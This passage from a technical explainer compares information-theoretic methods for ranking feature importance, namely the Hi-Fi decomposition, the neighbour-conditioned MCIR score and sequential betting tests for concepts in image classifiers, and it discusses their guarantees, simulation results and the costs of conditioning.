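Hi-Fi splits a feature's MCI score into three parts. "Hong" gets 1 redundant bit, and the presence of "bad" gets 1 synergistic bit.

In the 2024 paper, Hi-Fi correctly separated the redundant, unique and synergistic features among seven synthetic ones. On a dataset of chemical measurements, leaving out one feature at a time underestimated three redundant features, including density, while scoring each feature alone missed the synergistic role of residual sugar. Lazic and colleagues estimated the information with a nearest-neighbour method and recovered the known values on Gaussian data.

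For two features, Van Santen and colleagues show that Hi-Fi gives the smallest redundancy and synergy of any non-negative decomposition, and the largest unique parts. Its estimates are therefore conservative for interactions between features but not for unique information. In 21–100% of cases with three or four random sources, depending on the type of distribution, no non-negative decomposition could match Hi-Fi's minimum for every pair of source groups at once.

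### Conditioning on a few neighbours

Conditioning on a small set of neighbours N avoids searching every subset. MCIR, the October 2026 score from Sengupta and colleagues, does this with the formula

MCIR_i = 2U / (U + J), with U = I(Q; X_i | X_N) and J = I(Q; X_i, X_N),

where Q is the model's output, which can be a number instead of a label. The score rises with U/J, so both give the same ranking.

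The score reaches 1 when the feature adds information about the prediction but its neighbours alone provide none. Measured by presence, "bad" scores 1 if "not" is its neighbour. "Hong" and "Kong" both score 0 if each is the other's neighbour. Sengupta and colleagues point out that statistical dependence alone cannot show which of two duplicates is the original.

Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how much information a feature provides. A rare word that adds 0.001 bits to uninformative neighbours scores 1, while a word that adds 0.4 bits to a group with 0.9 bits in total scores only 0.62. The score is more useful for finding redundant features than for ranking features by importance.

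The method chooses each feature's neighbours from a list of the features most strongly related to it, for example up to six with a correlation of at least 0.6. It uses one neighbourhood size for all features, chosen by balancing how much the ranking changes between resampled datasets, how much dependence on the listed features remains, and a penalty for size. In a sensitivity test, it chose a size of one for all 48 combinations of sample size and penalties, so the test provides little evidence about whether the penalties help.

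Sengupta and colleagues prove that rescaling the features or the output doesn't change the score. They also bound the effect of estimation errors on the ranking. If every information estimate is within δ of its true value, and U + J is at least c for every feature, then at most 16Mδ/c of the pairs are in the wrong order. M is at least 1, and is larger when many scores are close together. Even with M = 1, δ = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the bound allows up to 32% of pairs to be in the wrong order.

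The clearest results come from a simulation in which household electricity use depended on four features. Sengupta and colleagues added noisy copies of the most important feature and checked whether the four originals kept their order in the ranking. MCIR reversed an average of 1.4 of the six pairs of original features with 5 to 20 copies, and 1.6 with 40. Plain mutual information reversed none with 5 copies but about four with 10 or more.

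In another simulation, a method that uses Shapley values to divide the output's variance assigned 66% of the credit to correlated stand-ins for the original features, while MCIR assigned them 1%. Removing either method's top features reduced accuracy at about the same rate.

Results with real data were mixed. In an image classifier, removing the 128 highest-ranked of 2,048 internal activations lowered accuracy from 96% to 84% when MCIR ranked them and to 90% when plain mutual information did. Plain mutual information did better than MCIR on the removal test for models of electricity demand in each of five Norwegian regions. Removal tests may favour rankings that place duplicates next to each other, because removing one copy has little effect while another remains.

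The choice of neighbours can also fail. In one simulation, one of five relevant features was the product of two others plus noise. Such a product is almost uncorrelated with either factor, so the correlation-based neighbour lists left out the interaction. MCIR's top five contained only 37% of the relevant features on average, while the top five by plain mutual information contained all of them.

### Ranking concepts by sequential tests

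One can test whether conditional information is zero instead of estimating it. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) does this for concepts in image classifiers, such as "forked tail" for a bird. For each concept, the null hypothesis is that the model's score for a class is independent of how strongly the concept is present, given all the other concepts. For example, "stick" may be associated with the prediction "dog" but independent of it given "tail" and "paws".

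The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and after each image

K_t = K_{t−1} (1 + v_t κ_t),

where v_t is the fraction of wealth at stake and κ_t is a payoff between −1 and 1. The payoff compares the real data with a version in which a random value, drawn to fit the image's other concepts, replaces the concept's value. If the null hypothesis is true, the two are indistinguishable and the average payoff is 0. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. At a 5% error rate, the test therefore declares a concept important when its wealth reaches 20.

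Testing many concepts requires stricter thresholds. With m concepts, the first must reach m/α, the second must reach half of that, and the third must reach a third of it. For 20 concepts and α = 5%, the thresholds are 400, 200, 133 and so on. These thresholds keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%.

Concepts that reach their threshold sooner rank higher. In simulations, stronger dependence led to faster rejection, but Teneggi and Sulam say that guarantees about rejection times are still an open question. The error control therefore applies to which concepts are on the list but not to their order. The test can also miss real dependence. In one simulation, a version with a linear measure of similarity did not detect conditional dependence at any strength, while a nonlinear version did.

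Two duplicate concepts would both fail the test, because neither adds information once the other is known. Two concepts could both pass if the prediction depends on their exclusive-or. The test requires sampling realistic values of each concept given all the others. Teneggi and Sulam consider this practical for about 20 concepts, but it would be much harder for thousands of words.

### What conditioning costs

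Conditioning makes estimation harder because the decoder must take more inputs. Ten words can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 texts provide less than one text per combination on average, even before counting the effects. The decoder then fits less well, and its lower bound becomes looser. Sengupta and colleagues compared a ranking from 2,000 observations with one from 5,000. The rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.31 when they increased the number of neighbours from 1 to 12.

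The conditional information is also a difference between two estimates, one with the feature and one without it. When the conditioning set contains many words or continuous effects, the estimate without the feature can no longer come from a table of counts. Both estimates then come from decoders, so their difference is not a lower bound on the conditional information.

The ranking also depends on further choices. Sequential conditioning depends on the order of the features, and MCIR depends on the choice of neighbours. Shapley values and MCI avoid these choices, but with 30 features each score involves 2²⁹ subsets (about 537 million), and the scores still change with the list of features included.

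A compromise that needs less computation is to rank features by their joint information and then check the top 50 in pairs, using presence alone. This takes 1,225 small tables of counts and no decoders. If the information from a word's presence falls to nearly 0 given whether the other word is present, as it does for "Hong" and "Kong", the word is redundant. If it rises, as it does for "bad" and "not", the words interact. The joint information includes the effect, so "bad" and "not" can reach the top 50 even though each word's presence alone scores 0. The check would still miss an exclusive-or of three words, because the presence of any two of them gives no information about the label.
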